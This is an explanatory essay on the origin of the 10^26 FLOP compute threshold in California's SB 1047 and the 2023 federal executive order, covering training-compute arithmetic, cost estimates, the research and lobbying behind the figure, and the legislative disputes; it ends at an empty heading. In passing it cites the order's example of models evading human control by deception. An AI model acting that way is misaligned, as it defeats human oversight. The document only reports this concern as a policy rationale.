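# Why California's SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP

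## Training compute and the federal 10^26 threshold of 2023

California's Senate Bill 1047 was a proposed state law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, the legislature passed it that summer, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The bill would have imposed safety duties on the developers of "covered models", defined mainly as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Biden had used the same number in an executive order three months before Wiener introduced the bill, and a group of researchers and company staff had suggested it in a July 2023 paper.

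### What the number counts

An AI model at issue here is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little until the model predicts its training data well. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of the arithmetic needed to make these adjustments, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these operations, and 10^26 is a hundred million billion billion.

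Nobody counts the steps one at a time. For language models, developers use a rule of thumb that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI set out in 2020:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which is two operations, and in about four more while the training procedure works out how to correct the prediction. Take a model with 500 billion parameters and a training text of 34 trillion tokens. Then 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.4 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26, just over the line. (Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and for those only the active part goes into the formula.)

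The 10^26 threshold is a total number of operations, but people often mistake it for a speed, partly because "FLOPS" commonly stands for operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. A single Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, does roughly 10^15 operations per second and would need about three thousand years to reach 10^26. A cluster that does 10^20 per second would need a million seconds, or 11.6 days, if it ran at its theoretical maximum. Real clusters reach perhaps a third to a half of their maximum, so three to five weeks is more realistic.

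In September 2024, an Associated Press story mistakenly described the threshold, which is a total count of training operations, as a speed. The story, which ran on ABC News as *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, put the threshold at 10^26 operations "per second" and spoke of 100 septillion "calculations each second". The opening that Tulane University posted has the right wording. A machine that fast would equal a million of the computing clusters that the executive order treated as large.

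### Where the known models stood

| Training run or legal line | Operations | Fraction of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal line for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 | 1/1,000 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | about 1/320 |
| EU AI Act line | 10^25 | 1/10 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate) | about 1/5 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google, 2023) | 5 × 10^25 (estimate) | about 1/2 |
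| Federal general line, later SB 1047's | 10^26 | 1 |

The GPT-3 figure is reliable because the formula needs only the model's size (175 billion parameters) and the amount of training text (300 billion tokens), and OpenAI published both. The companies disclosed neither number for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Those estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that infers training compute from public information about hardware, training time and performance. An error of a factor of two in either direction would not be surprising. Doubling the GPT-4 estimate would still leave it well below 10^26, but doubling the Gemini Ultra estimate would put it at about 10^26. Still, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports no known model above 10^26 when it was written.

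### Why regulators wanted a line in compute

To require safety precautions during training, a regulator has to decide which models to cover before they exist and can be tested. Compute is one of the few properties a developer knows at that stage, because large training runs are expensive enough that developers plan the total in advance. An auditor can check that total afterwards. The cost of training also rises with compute, so a university laboratory or small company can't reach 10^26 FLOP by accident, and a high threshold spares them without a separate exemption for small firms.

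The remaining reason is that compute tracks performance, at least on average. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's compute, data and parameters and its prediction errors on text it has not seen. Particular skills improve much less predictably with scale. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic in the GPT-3 family, where small models scored close to zero and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, nobody can say in advance which larger model will acquire a dangerous skill, which is a reason to have some compute threshold. It is not a reason to choose any particular one, and nothing in the scaling literature identifies 10^26 as the point where danger begins.

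Compute is also an incomplete measure of risk. The same article cites research finding that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, so a result that took 10^26 operations at one date would take a quarter as many eighteen months later. Refinements after the main training run can add as much capability as a fivefold increase in compute, and in some cases more than a twentyfold increase. Specialised models can be dangerous even at very small scales. When researchers used a drug-discovery tool called MegaSyn to find toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. There was also no agreed way to count training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of the main training phase, while some laws also include later refinement.

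Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, objected in a statement to the Senate that judging a model's risk by its compute is like judging a motor's risk by its horsepower, when a motor of any size can go into a dangerous device. This seems right about measuring risk, but it has less force against using compute as a filter, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends. Models that cross the threshold then get closer scrutiny to determine how dangerous they are. Licensing authorities likewise sort motorcycles by engine power. Whether a law uses its threshold as a filter depends on the duties it imposes on models that cross it.

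### The proposal of July 2023

The number 10^26 appears in an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper whose 24 listed authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues for safety standards, registration and possibly licences for "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Appendix A covers how a statute could define these models. The definition has to work before training begins, but the authors conceded that no rigorous method existed for telling in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous. They discussed some options without making a definite recommendation.

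The simplest approach was to presume that any general-purpose model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, might be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues listed its advantages as simplicity, objectivity, the possibility of applying it before training, and a correlation with the developer's ability to pay for compliance. The drawback they gave was algorithmic progress, which makes models below a fixed threshold more capable every year. They suggested lowering the threshold over time by a formula tied to how new models score on standard tests, much as American statutes adjust sums of money for inflation. On this view, a fixed threshold becomes too lax, whereas industry critics of compute thresholds have mostly worried that ordinary models will eventually exceed it.

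They saw a second gap, in which a developer could stop training just below the threshold and publish the model, and somebody else could train it further until the combined total exceeded the threshold. They raised the idea of minimal requirements for publishing models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold. For a threshold of 10^26, that would mean models from 10^24 or 10^25 upwards. The requirements would have applied to GPT-4 if OpenAI had wanted to release it openly.

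Another option used no fixed number. If testing has shown a model to be safe, any model expected to perform worse should also be safe, so regulation need only cover models that might outperform the best one shown to be safe. Such a rule would update itself, and its scope would narrow as evidence came in. The paper judged the comparison "far from straightforward", because a new model might use less compute than the safe one but have a better algorithm or better data, and a regulator would need sensitive technical information to tell a trivial difference from a risky one.

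The appendix then uses 10^26 for a second purpose. Because any definition would probably cover too many models, it calls for clear exemptions for those with no reasonable chance of being dangerous. It suggests an initial blanket exemption below "(say) 1E26 FLOP", chiefly to protect small and academic developers. A footnote estimates that a run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone. The appendix thus uses the same figure both as a level above which to suspect danger and as a level below which to rule it out. These uses are compatible but require different evidence, and the appendix derives the number for neither. It offers only a general correlation between compute and capability, and the observation that no existing general-purpose model appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

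One of the paper's 24 authors, Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere's research lab, became a leading critic of the approach. A year later, she wrote that compute thresholds "as currently implemented are shortsighted", ABC News reported. According to the paper, being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim in it.

### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence. The section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies to report on "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these mostly by capability, as broadly trained models with at least tens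 of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk. Examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control by deception.

A company cannot easily tell whether an unfinished model fits that description, so section 4.2(b) supplied numbers. The reporting duties would apply to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
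- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data centre, with internal networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training

Counting integer operations as well prevented developers from avoiding the threshold by doing some of the arithmetic in whole numbers. The biological threshold, 10^23, is a thousand times lower because specialised models in that field need far less compute than a general language model. GPT-3 had passed 10^23 in 2020, but the biological threshold would not have covered it because its training data was ordinary text. The cluster threshold is a speed that fits the main threshold well, since a cluster that fast could in theory complete a 10^26 run in under two weeks.

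Developers above the threshold had to report their training plans, who owned and held the trained model's parameters (the "weights"), how they protected the training process and the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A separate provision, section 4.2(c), directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The interim test for those models required both 10^26 operations and a cluster of the stated size.

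The order's reporting rules did not amount to a licence or a ban. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), a report for Time magazine, quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who called it "totally unclear" what would follow if a company reported a failed test. A threshold set too low would therefore do little harm, because the developer of a harmless model above it would only have to complete some paperwork.

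The numbers were also provisional. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. The figures in the order applied only until the Secretary defined those conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The European line

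The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Above that level, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and hence poses systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, it covers GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which were already in use. The gap between the EU and federal thresholds is in effect somewhat wider than a factor of ten, because the EU counts compute from every activity meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

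The EU had decided that the best existing models warranted this kind of oversight, while the federal threshold excluded every known model.

### Who chose 10^26, and why

The order deliberately left out existing models. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Henshall that at a White House briefing he attended before the order's release, an administration official said the threshold would miss current models but probably catch the next generation of leading ones. CSET (2023) likewise reported in its November newsletter that officials expected the order to cover the next generation. That expectation was consistent with Epoch's finding, cited by Henshall, that the compute behind leading models was doubling every six months. At that pace, the fivefold gap between GPT-4 and 10^26 would close in about fourteen months.

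No one who drafted the order is known to have publicly explained who picked 10^26, what alternatives they considered, or whether they did any calculation beyond looking at GPT-4.

Circumstantial evidence links the threshold to RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US government. In April 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Senate subcommittee testimony of RAND's president, Jason Matheny (2023), proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and models. His example for a training run was 10^27 "bit operations". Matheny gave no conversion to FLOP, but if one counts a 16-bit calculation as sixteen bit operations, as US export rules for chips then did, his figure is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. On 19 September, six weeks before the executive order, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, testimony by his colleague Jeff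 Alstott (2023) to another Senate subcommittee, said that security duties could begin at frontier models trained with more than 10^26 operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before". Both men had previously worked on technology policy in the White House.

Senator Ted Cruz pursued the connection in a Senate Commerce Committee letter (2024) to Matheny, which cites Politico's reporting that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which contains the thresholds. RAND's spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. Cruz was a hostile source, and he overstated the match when he claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott had suggested that the government could hold back an unsafe model,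 and the order does not grant that power. But the overlap in section 4 is considerable, and no one disputes that RAND was involved in some form. The letter does not address who chose the 10^26 figure.

There is also no evidence that the drafters, or Alstott, took the 10^26 figure from Anderljung and colleagues. It is plausible that they did, since the paper came first and people in this small field would very likely have read it. They could also plausibly have reached the figure independently. It was the only realistic choice for anyone who wanted a round power of ten that excluded GPT-4 but covered its successors, because the leading models had already passed 10^25 and 10^27 was almost fifty times GPT-4's estimated training compute.

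## The February 2024 definition and the reasons given for it

Wiener's first AI safety bill, SB 294, already used training compute to decide which models to regulate, but it gave no number. He unveiled it on 13 September 2023, two months after Anderljung and colleagues had floated 10^26 and almost seven weeks before President Biden signed the executive order. SB 294 was an "intent bill", which could not move through the legislature at that point in the year and served mainly to draw comments. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2023) says that the amount of computing power behind a model would trigger the requirements. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME, in *California Bill Proposes Regulating AI at State Level* (2023), that the bill ran to less than three pages and did not specify the threshold. Wiener told him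 that state lawmakers should settle it: "That is to be discussed and decided."

Wiener planned to add the details by January 2024. The compute trigger therefore predates the executive order, but the 10^26 FLOP figure became public only after it.

SB 1047 had three sponsors, which in California are outside organisations that back a bill and often help write it. Eric He (2024) reported in a Politico analysis, *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark*, that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had the largest input into the regulations. The fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Economic Security California worked mostly on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, and Encode Justice, a youth-led coalition, on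 advocacy and lobbying. The Action Fund is therefore the most likely outside source of the covered-model definition, but Eric He did not report who proposed 10^26.

### The text of 7 February

The bill's full name was the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Its definition of a covered model had two paragraphs, the first of which contained two separate tests. A model could qualify in any of these ways:

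- **Compute criterion:** its developer trained it with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations "in 2024".
- **Similar-performance clause:** it "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on the benchmarks, or standard tests, commonly used for the best foundation models. Industry best practice and standard-setting organisations would determine this.
- **Second paragraph:** it fell below "the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but was "of otherwise similar general capability".

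The position of the words "in 2024" is puzzling. If they go with "trained", the compute criterion covers only models trained during 2024. A bill passed in 2024 would normally take effect in January 2025, and the first duties in this one applied before training began, so the criterion would have missed every model it was meant for. The year may instead belong to the comparison, so that a later model would count if it performed like a 10^26 model of 2024. The bill's later history supports this second reading. The version of 20 March put the comparison with a 10^26 model "in 2024" in a separate paragraph. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, notes that Wiener had agreed to delete the same words from the compute criterion, where they remained by mistake.

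The definition's reference to 2024 matters because algorithms improve. At the pace cited earlier, a developer could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 after about two and a half years. The similar-performance clause would have kept covering such models as their compute fell. In effect, it would have lowered the threshold over time, as Anderljung and colleagues had recommended, but by comparing test scores instead of applying a formula. In February 2024, the comparison had no fixed reference point, because no known model had reached 10^26 operations and there were no known scores to compare against.

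The second paragraph seems aimed at a model that does badly on one test, by accident or design, but is otherwise as capable as the rest. It is loosely drafted, because it refers to a benchmark threshold that the first paragraph does not set. Eric He, summarising the bill for Politico's professional readers, took the phrase to mean the 10^26 threshold itself.

The bill also let a developer above the threshold use a planned model's expected performance to make a positive safety determination, a finding that the developer could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. The developer could do so if the model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than another model with such a determination, or than a model outside the bill that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". A company planning an inefficient 10^26 run that it expected to do worse than GPT-4 on every test could have used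 this route. This provision closely resembles the option in the 2023 paper that had no fixed number.

### What the bill took from the executive order

The bill's compute criterion repeats fifteen consecutive words of the order, from "was trained" to "floating-point operations". The definition of a computing cluster is stronger evidence of borrowing because its wording is so unusual. Both texts describe machines "transitively connected" (linked directly or through one another) by data-centre networking and give the same figures for networking and computing capacity. The February bill dropped "per second" after "100 gigabits", and the March version restored it. The bill also left out the order's condition that the machines stand in a single data centre.

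KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* reported that Wiener said his legislation drew heavily on the order, and the Judiciary Committee analysis states that the bill "uses the same threshold". Together with the absence of a number in SB 294, this is good evidence that California took 10^26 from the order. The evidence for where the White House got the number is much weaker.

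The February bill replaced the federal scheme's description of a dual-use foundation model, which referred to capabilities and number of parameters, with its own benchmark comparisons. It also left out the Secretary of Commerce's power to revise the threshold, writing 10^26 into statute and letting no official change it.

The third omission was the lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This is odd, because the creation of a biological weapon is among the first harms the bill lists. The similar-performance clause would probably not have covered these models, because the usual benchmarks for general-purpose models don't measure skill at designing proteins or viruses. Neither Wiener's press release nor the committee analysis gives a reason, but cost is a plausible one. A training run of 10^23 operations would have cost around $100,000, which a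 university laboratory can afford. Including such models would therefore have contradicted Wiener's promise that the bill would affect only a few very large companies.

### From reports to safety duties

Under the executive order, a developer that crossed 10^26 had to send information to the government. Under the February bill, it had to work through a sequence of steps:

1. Before training, the developer decides whether it can make a positive safety determination, allowing for a margin of safety and for modifications after training. If it can, it certifies this to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury.
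2. If it can't, it must protect the model against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, follow official and industry guidance, and adopt a written safety protocol with specific tests. It may not begin training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains.
3. After training, it tests the model and considers again whether it can make the determination.
4. If it still can't, it needs safeguards before release, may not release the model while an unreasonable risk remains, and certifies its compliance every year.

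Fines could reach 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. If that cost were $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Advocates of compute thresholds recommend this kind of filter, but it would have exempted few models before training. Judiciary Committee staff thought it likely that most developers would be unable to make the determination that early. Most models above the threshold would then have been subject to the full set of precautions at least until their developers had finished testing them. The same number would therefore have had greater consequences in California, where even the developer of a harmless model would have had to write a protocol, secure the weights and run a test programme, or swear that none of this was necessary.

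### Wiener's explanation

Wiener explained the 10^26 threshold in a statement that the Judiciary Committee reprinted in its April analysis. He said that a model's average performance is linked to the compute used to train it, and that the largest models so far had used "only about 10^25 FLOP". Tests by developers and independent auditors suggested that these models did not have hazardous capabilities but did show warning signs that substantially larger ones might. A model above 10^26 would be larger than any yet trained, and without testing nobody could rule out that it was dangerous. He concluded that testing models above that threshold was "prudent and reasonable".

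This is a legitimate argument from ignorance. Wiener claimed only that evidence of safety was lacking by 10^26, not that danger begins there. But the evidence stopped at a lower level of compute. On Epoch AI's estimates, a company could have trained a model with nearly twice the compute of Gemini Ultra, and more than four times that of GPT-4, without meeting the compute criterion. Evidence cited by the bill's sponsors also points to a lower threshold. The Center for AI Safety quoted METR, a nonprofit that had tested early versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, as saying that developers now needed to check carefully any system "more capable than Claude and GPT-4". Wiener's reasoning supports a threshold somewhere above the tested models, but not a specific number. The federal precedent and the convenience of a round number better explain the choice of 10^26.

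By July, the emphasis had shifted to the models below the threshold. Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains startups, had objected that the technology was still changing and that 10^26 might not capture the risks of future models. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter of 1 July to that firm and the venture capital investor Andreessen Horowitz. He wrote that the threshold was "a clear way to exclude" many models known to lack the ability to cause critical harm. Developers had tested the publicly released models for highly hazardous capabilities, he wrote, and none of those models had used 10^26 operations. He added that the White House used the same threshold, and that the threshold did not cover developers at or below the current level of compute.

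The two explanations are compatible, and they match the two uses that Anderljung and colleagues had made of the figure. However, the July explanation has a weakness, because tests showing that existing models are safe provide little evidence about a new model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which the compute criterion would also have exempted. Wiener was careful to write of "many models" rather than every model below the threshold.

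Both explanations also depend on the date. "Larger than any model trained today" stops being true as soon as somebody trains a larger one, and after a few years of safe 10^26 models there would be little reason to test each new one. In its 18 June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that the threshold might be too high or too low. Its staff thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and "not unthinkable" that some future 10^25 model would. They also allowed that 10^26 models might be completely harmless, in which case testing them all could overwhelm the Frontier Model Division. The committee therefore proposed letting the Division reset the compute threshold from 2027.

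Setting the threshold above every existing model also had a political advantage. Eric He remarked that going after models that did not yet exist might provoke less vociferous opposition than regulating current ones. This was his own observation. Just before it, he quotes Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, who told him that the sponsors wanted to cover the biggest harms "in a politically reasonable way", but Gandhi was explaining the choice of harms, such as leaving out election interference. The sponsors may well have thought of this advantage, but they did not give it as a reason for 10^26 in any published statement. Wiener did use the absence of such models as a selling point, telling a hearing that the bill was about very large models that "as far as we know, do not exist today", as ABC News reported in *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies*.

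### The $100 million claim

The other argument for the threshold was that the duties would fall only on a handful of extremely large developers. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener (2024) wrote in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that a system that met the threshold "would cost over $100,000,000 to train". Encode Justice told the Judiciary Committee that such models would cost at least $100 million. These were predictions about the cost of training at 10^26 FLOP, and the February bill set no minimum training cost. Until Wiener added one later, out of concern for startups, a cheaper model could still have qualified through the similar-performance clause.

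The prediction is easy to check. An H100 chip performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 10^26 operations take 10^11 chip-seconds, or 28 million chip-hours, at full speed. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, they take 69 million chip-hours. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which expected to train models of this size, estimated the cost at the time in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). He assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour for a customer with a bulk discount. He also assumed 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, and then added 50 per cent for bugs and failed runs.

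| Chips and number format | Share of full speed | Chip-hours | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, at $2 an hour | 100% | 28 million | $56 million |
| H100, 16-bit, at $2 an hour | 40% | 69 million | $139 million |
| H100, 8-bit, at $2 an hour (Clark) | 40% | 35 million | $69 million |
| The same, with Clark's allowance for failures | 40% | 52 million | $104 million |
| A100 (the previous chip), 16-bit, at $0.80 an hour (Clark) | 60% | 148 million | $119 million |

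The first row is a theoretical minimum for 16-bit training that no real cluster achieves. The others run from $69 million to $139 million, so $100 million was a fair round figure for early 2024. "Over" $100 million was a little too confident, because a skilled developer using 8-bit numbers could have spent less if little went wrong, and the bill would have counted each 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. The cost was also bound to fall. The 16-bit run at 40 per cent of full speed costs less than $100 million once chips rent for less than $1.44 an hour. However, these estimates leave out staff, data and earlier experiments, and a customer without a bulk discount would have paid more.

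Clark's estimate also bears on the claim about a handful of developers. He thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, though some probably would. By the same method, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $10 million. He believed that many companies had already spent more than that, and guessed that the French startup Mistral was one of them. If Wiener had copied the European threshold of 10^25 instead of the federal one, he could not have told California's startups that the bill would not affect them.

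## First reactions and the dispute over "similar performance", February to June 2024

The first public commentators on SB 1047 raised few objections to the 10^26 FLOP threshold itself, which even a critic of the bill called high. They argued about the similar-performance clause, which could cover a model trained with far less compute. Senator Wiener rewrote the clause in March and removed it in June.

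### Two readings in February

Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at Stanford's Hoover Institution, published *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024) within days of the bill's introduction. He thought the 10^26 FLOP threshold "likely" came from President Biden's executive order, and that it was so high it might not even apply to GPT-4. Safety advocates had argued that a threshold like this would confine regulation to companies with billions to spend. Ball objected that the bill would apply to startups too, because it also covered any model that performed as well as a model above the threshold, however much compute was used to train it.

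As evidence, Ball pointed to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. In 2022 it was among the best models available and had hundreds of billions of parameters. By early 2024, almost every week, developers were releasing open models (models whose weights anyone can download and modify) that matched or beat it with a small fraction of the parameters. Ball concluded that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". He also found the definition's second paragraph, on models of "otherwise similar general capability", "a bit baffling". He wrote that it could be sloppy drafting, but that someone might one day apply it to every general-purpose language model.

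Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who thought the bill would do some good, answered him the same month in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024). He thought the definition clearly targeted frontier models. As he read the clause, a model had to match the best current models overall, and a high score on a few tests wouldn't be enough. Among existing models, he thought at most GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude might qualify, and he was unsure about Claude. He didn't think any open model qualified. A few had benchmark scores close to GPT-4's, but he attributed this to developers tuning their models for the tests. The open developers he thought might have to worry later were Meta and Mistral, and he did not regard either as a small startup.

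The two men assumed different standards of comparison. If a model has to match the best models of its own day, the standard rises as better models are released, and a startup that stays a year behind the leaders never meets it. If the standard is a fixed level of performance, the startup eventually meets it as training gets cheaper. The February text mentioned "state-of-the-art foundation models" only to identify the benchmarks. Grammatically, it compared a model with one trained on more than 10^26 operations, which is closer to the fixed standard Ball assumed.

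Ball's conclusion about open models still doesn't follow. GPT-3.5 was well below the bill's standard, so the open models that had caught up with GPT-3.5 were too, and their developers would have had no duties. The developer of a covered model could also publish it after making a positive safety determination. Ball's argument works better as a forecast that the clause would apply to more and more developers.

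Mowshowitz also answered the forecast by saying that any model behind the frontier could "automatically" get a positive safety determination. This overstates what the bill offered, because a developer could use the benchmark shortcut only by comparing its model with one already accepted as safe. If the leading developers could not clear their own models, the companies just behind them would have had no model to compare theirs with. Mowshowitz saw a different weakness, that a developer could qualify by deliberately doing badly on the tests.

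Their exchange also bears on the supporters' frequent claim that the bill covered no existing model. Encode Justice, one of the sponsors, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that models trained with over 10^26 operations "do not yet publicly exist". The available estimates supported this, but they ruled out coverage only under the compute criterion. Nobody could rule out that Gemini Ultra would qualify on performance, because there was no 10^26 model to compare it with. The committee's staff blurred this distinction when, just after explaining the threshold, they wrote that the bill focused on "frontier models" and gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as current examples.

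### The rewrite of 20 March

Wiener's amendments of 20 March applied the ambiguous words "in 2024" to the model used for comparison. The new clause covered a model trained with enough compute that "it could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The committee approved the bill with amendments by nine votes to none on 2 April, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The California Legislature's print of 16 April omits "in 2024" from the compute criterion, as well as the paragraph that had baffled Ball.

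The standard was now fixed at 2024 performance, as Ball had assumed. In the short run, however, the rewrite narrowed the clause, since matching GPT-4 no longer affected whether a model was covered. Mowshowitz revised his count accordingly. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* (2024), published in the magazine Asterisk in May, he wrote that GPT-4, Claude Opus and the current versions of Gemini would fall outside the bill. He said the largest version of Llama 3, which Meta was still training, might or might not reach the threshold.

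The March version made the choice of benchmarks even less clear. The February text had left it to industry best practice and standard-setting organisations, which was vague but gave developers somewhere to look. The new text referred only to benchmarks "commonly used" to measure the general performance of leading models. Judiciary Committee staff complained that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity" and asked who would determine what those benchmarks were. Wiener promised to work on the problem.

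### What algorithmic progress does to a fixed standard

Suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, slightly faster than the nine-month estimate cited earlier. Two years contain three such halvings, so the performance that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take

10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations

in 2026. This is less than the estimated compute of GPT-4. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in 2024 and chip prices never fell, a developer could reach the same performance for $12.5 million after two years and for about $1.6 million after four.

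The bill's supporters saw this as the reason to have the clause. In their view, a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its developer trained it cheaply. The Judiciary Committee staff likewise explained that the clause was meant to keep models powerful enough to cause critical harm within the bill as training became more efficient. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, similarly described the bill to the committee as a way of testing systems "beyond a certain level of capability".

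Startups would still face the cost of writing a safety protocol, securing the weights and testing for hazardous capabilities, which does not fall in step with the cost of training. If that work cost $1 million, it would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run, 8 per cent to a $12.5 million run and more than 60 per cent to a $1.6 million run. As training costs fell, Wiener's assurance that the duties applied only to a "very small handful" of developers with models costing over $100 million would have become less accurate each year, unless most of the later models qualified for an exemption.

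Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, went further and called the clause anti-competitive. As Mowshowitz reported it, Chilson thought the clause was meant to deny cheaper compliance to anyone who matched the big companies with a smaller model. Mowshowitz replied that it was meant to make capable models safe, and that 10^26 was the best available approximation for "likely to have sufficiently advanced capabilities". He seems right about the purpose, because exempting the cheaper of two equally capable models would make no sense in a law meant to regulate capability. But the clause could still be anti-competitive in effect. Mowshowitz accepted that the rules might help established companies to some extent, though he expected compliance to cost little compared with the compute for training.

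That expectation rested partly on the exemption, which Wiener had renamed the "limited duty exemption" in April. Mowshowitz argued that if it became clear in 2025 that the best models of 2024 had no hazardous capabilities, developers of equivalent models could claim the exemption and release them without further safeguards. In that case the clause would apply to many companies but place little burden on most of them. The burden would be heavy if the 2024-level models turned out to be dangerous, as the bill's supporters intended.

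### The organised opposition

Nine groups had registered opposition by the April hearing, nearly all of them business or trade associations. About forty organisations supported the bill, including a few small AI companies such as Elicit and Imbue.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Judiciary Committee that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition's thresholds meant in practice, and that they would "become obsolete within a year", so the legislature would have to change the law again. The coalition also objected to equating a model's size with its risk, arguing that smaller or weaker models could be much more dangerous than large ones and that the definition was therefore both too broad and too narrow.

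The first two complaints conflict. The similar-performance clause protected the bill against obsolescence, since it would have followed algorithmic progress without a new vote, but it was also the main source of the uncertainty. A plain number would have been clear but would have become outdated faster. The complaint about size is partly mistaken, because the compute criterion counts operations, and a fairly small model can pass 10^26 if its developer trains it on enough text. The underlying point about risk is sound, as the drug-discovery tool MegaSyn had shown, but it is a reason to cover some small models as well. The coalition did not ask for that and preferred to wait for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its work on standards.

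The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill would entrench the incumbents and lead to fewer new models, because it gave "special treatment" to the largest existing models and to derivative models, which other developers build on top of them. The bill did put much lighter duties on derivative models, so building on an incumbent's model could have been cheaper than training a competitor from scratch. But the incumbents had no exemption and would probably have been the first to carry the full duties. A new company training below 10^26 FLOP would have had no duties unless its model was good enough to come under the similar-performance clause. The Chamber's argument therefore depended heavily on that clause, although the passages the committee quoted do not mention it.

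The group continued to make the argument after the clause was removed. Its campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes wording that entered the bill only in June. There the group complains that developers of original models must report safety incidents involving "any derivative version". The June text limited this requirement to versions in the developer's own custody, control or possession.

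### The $100 million condition

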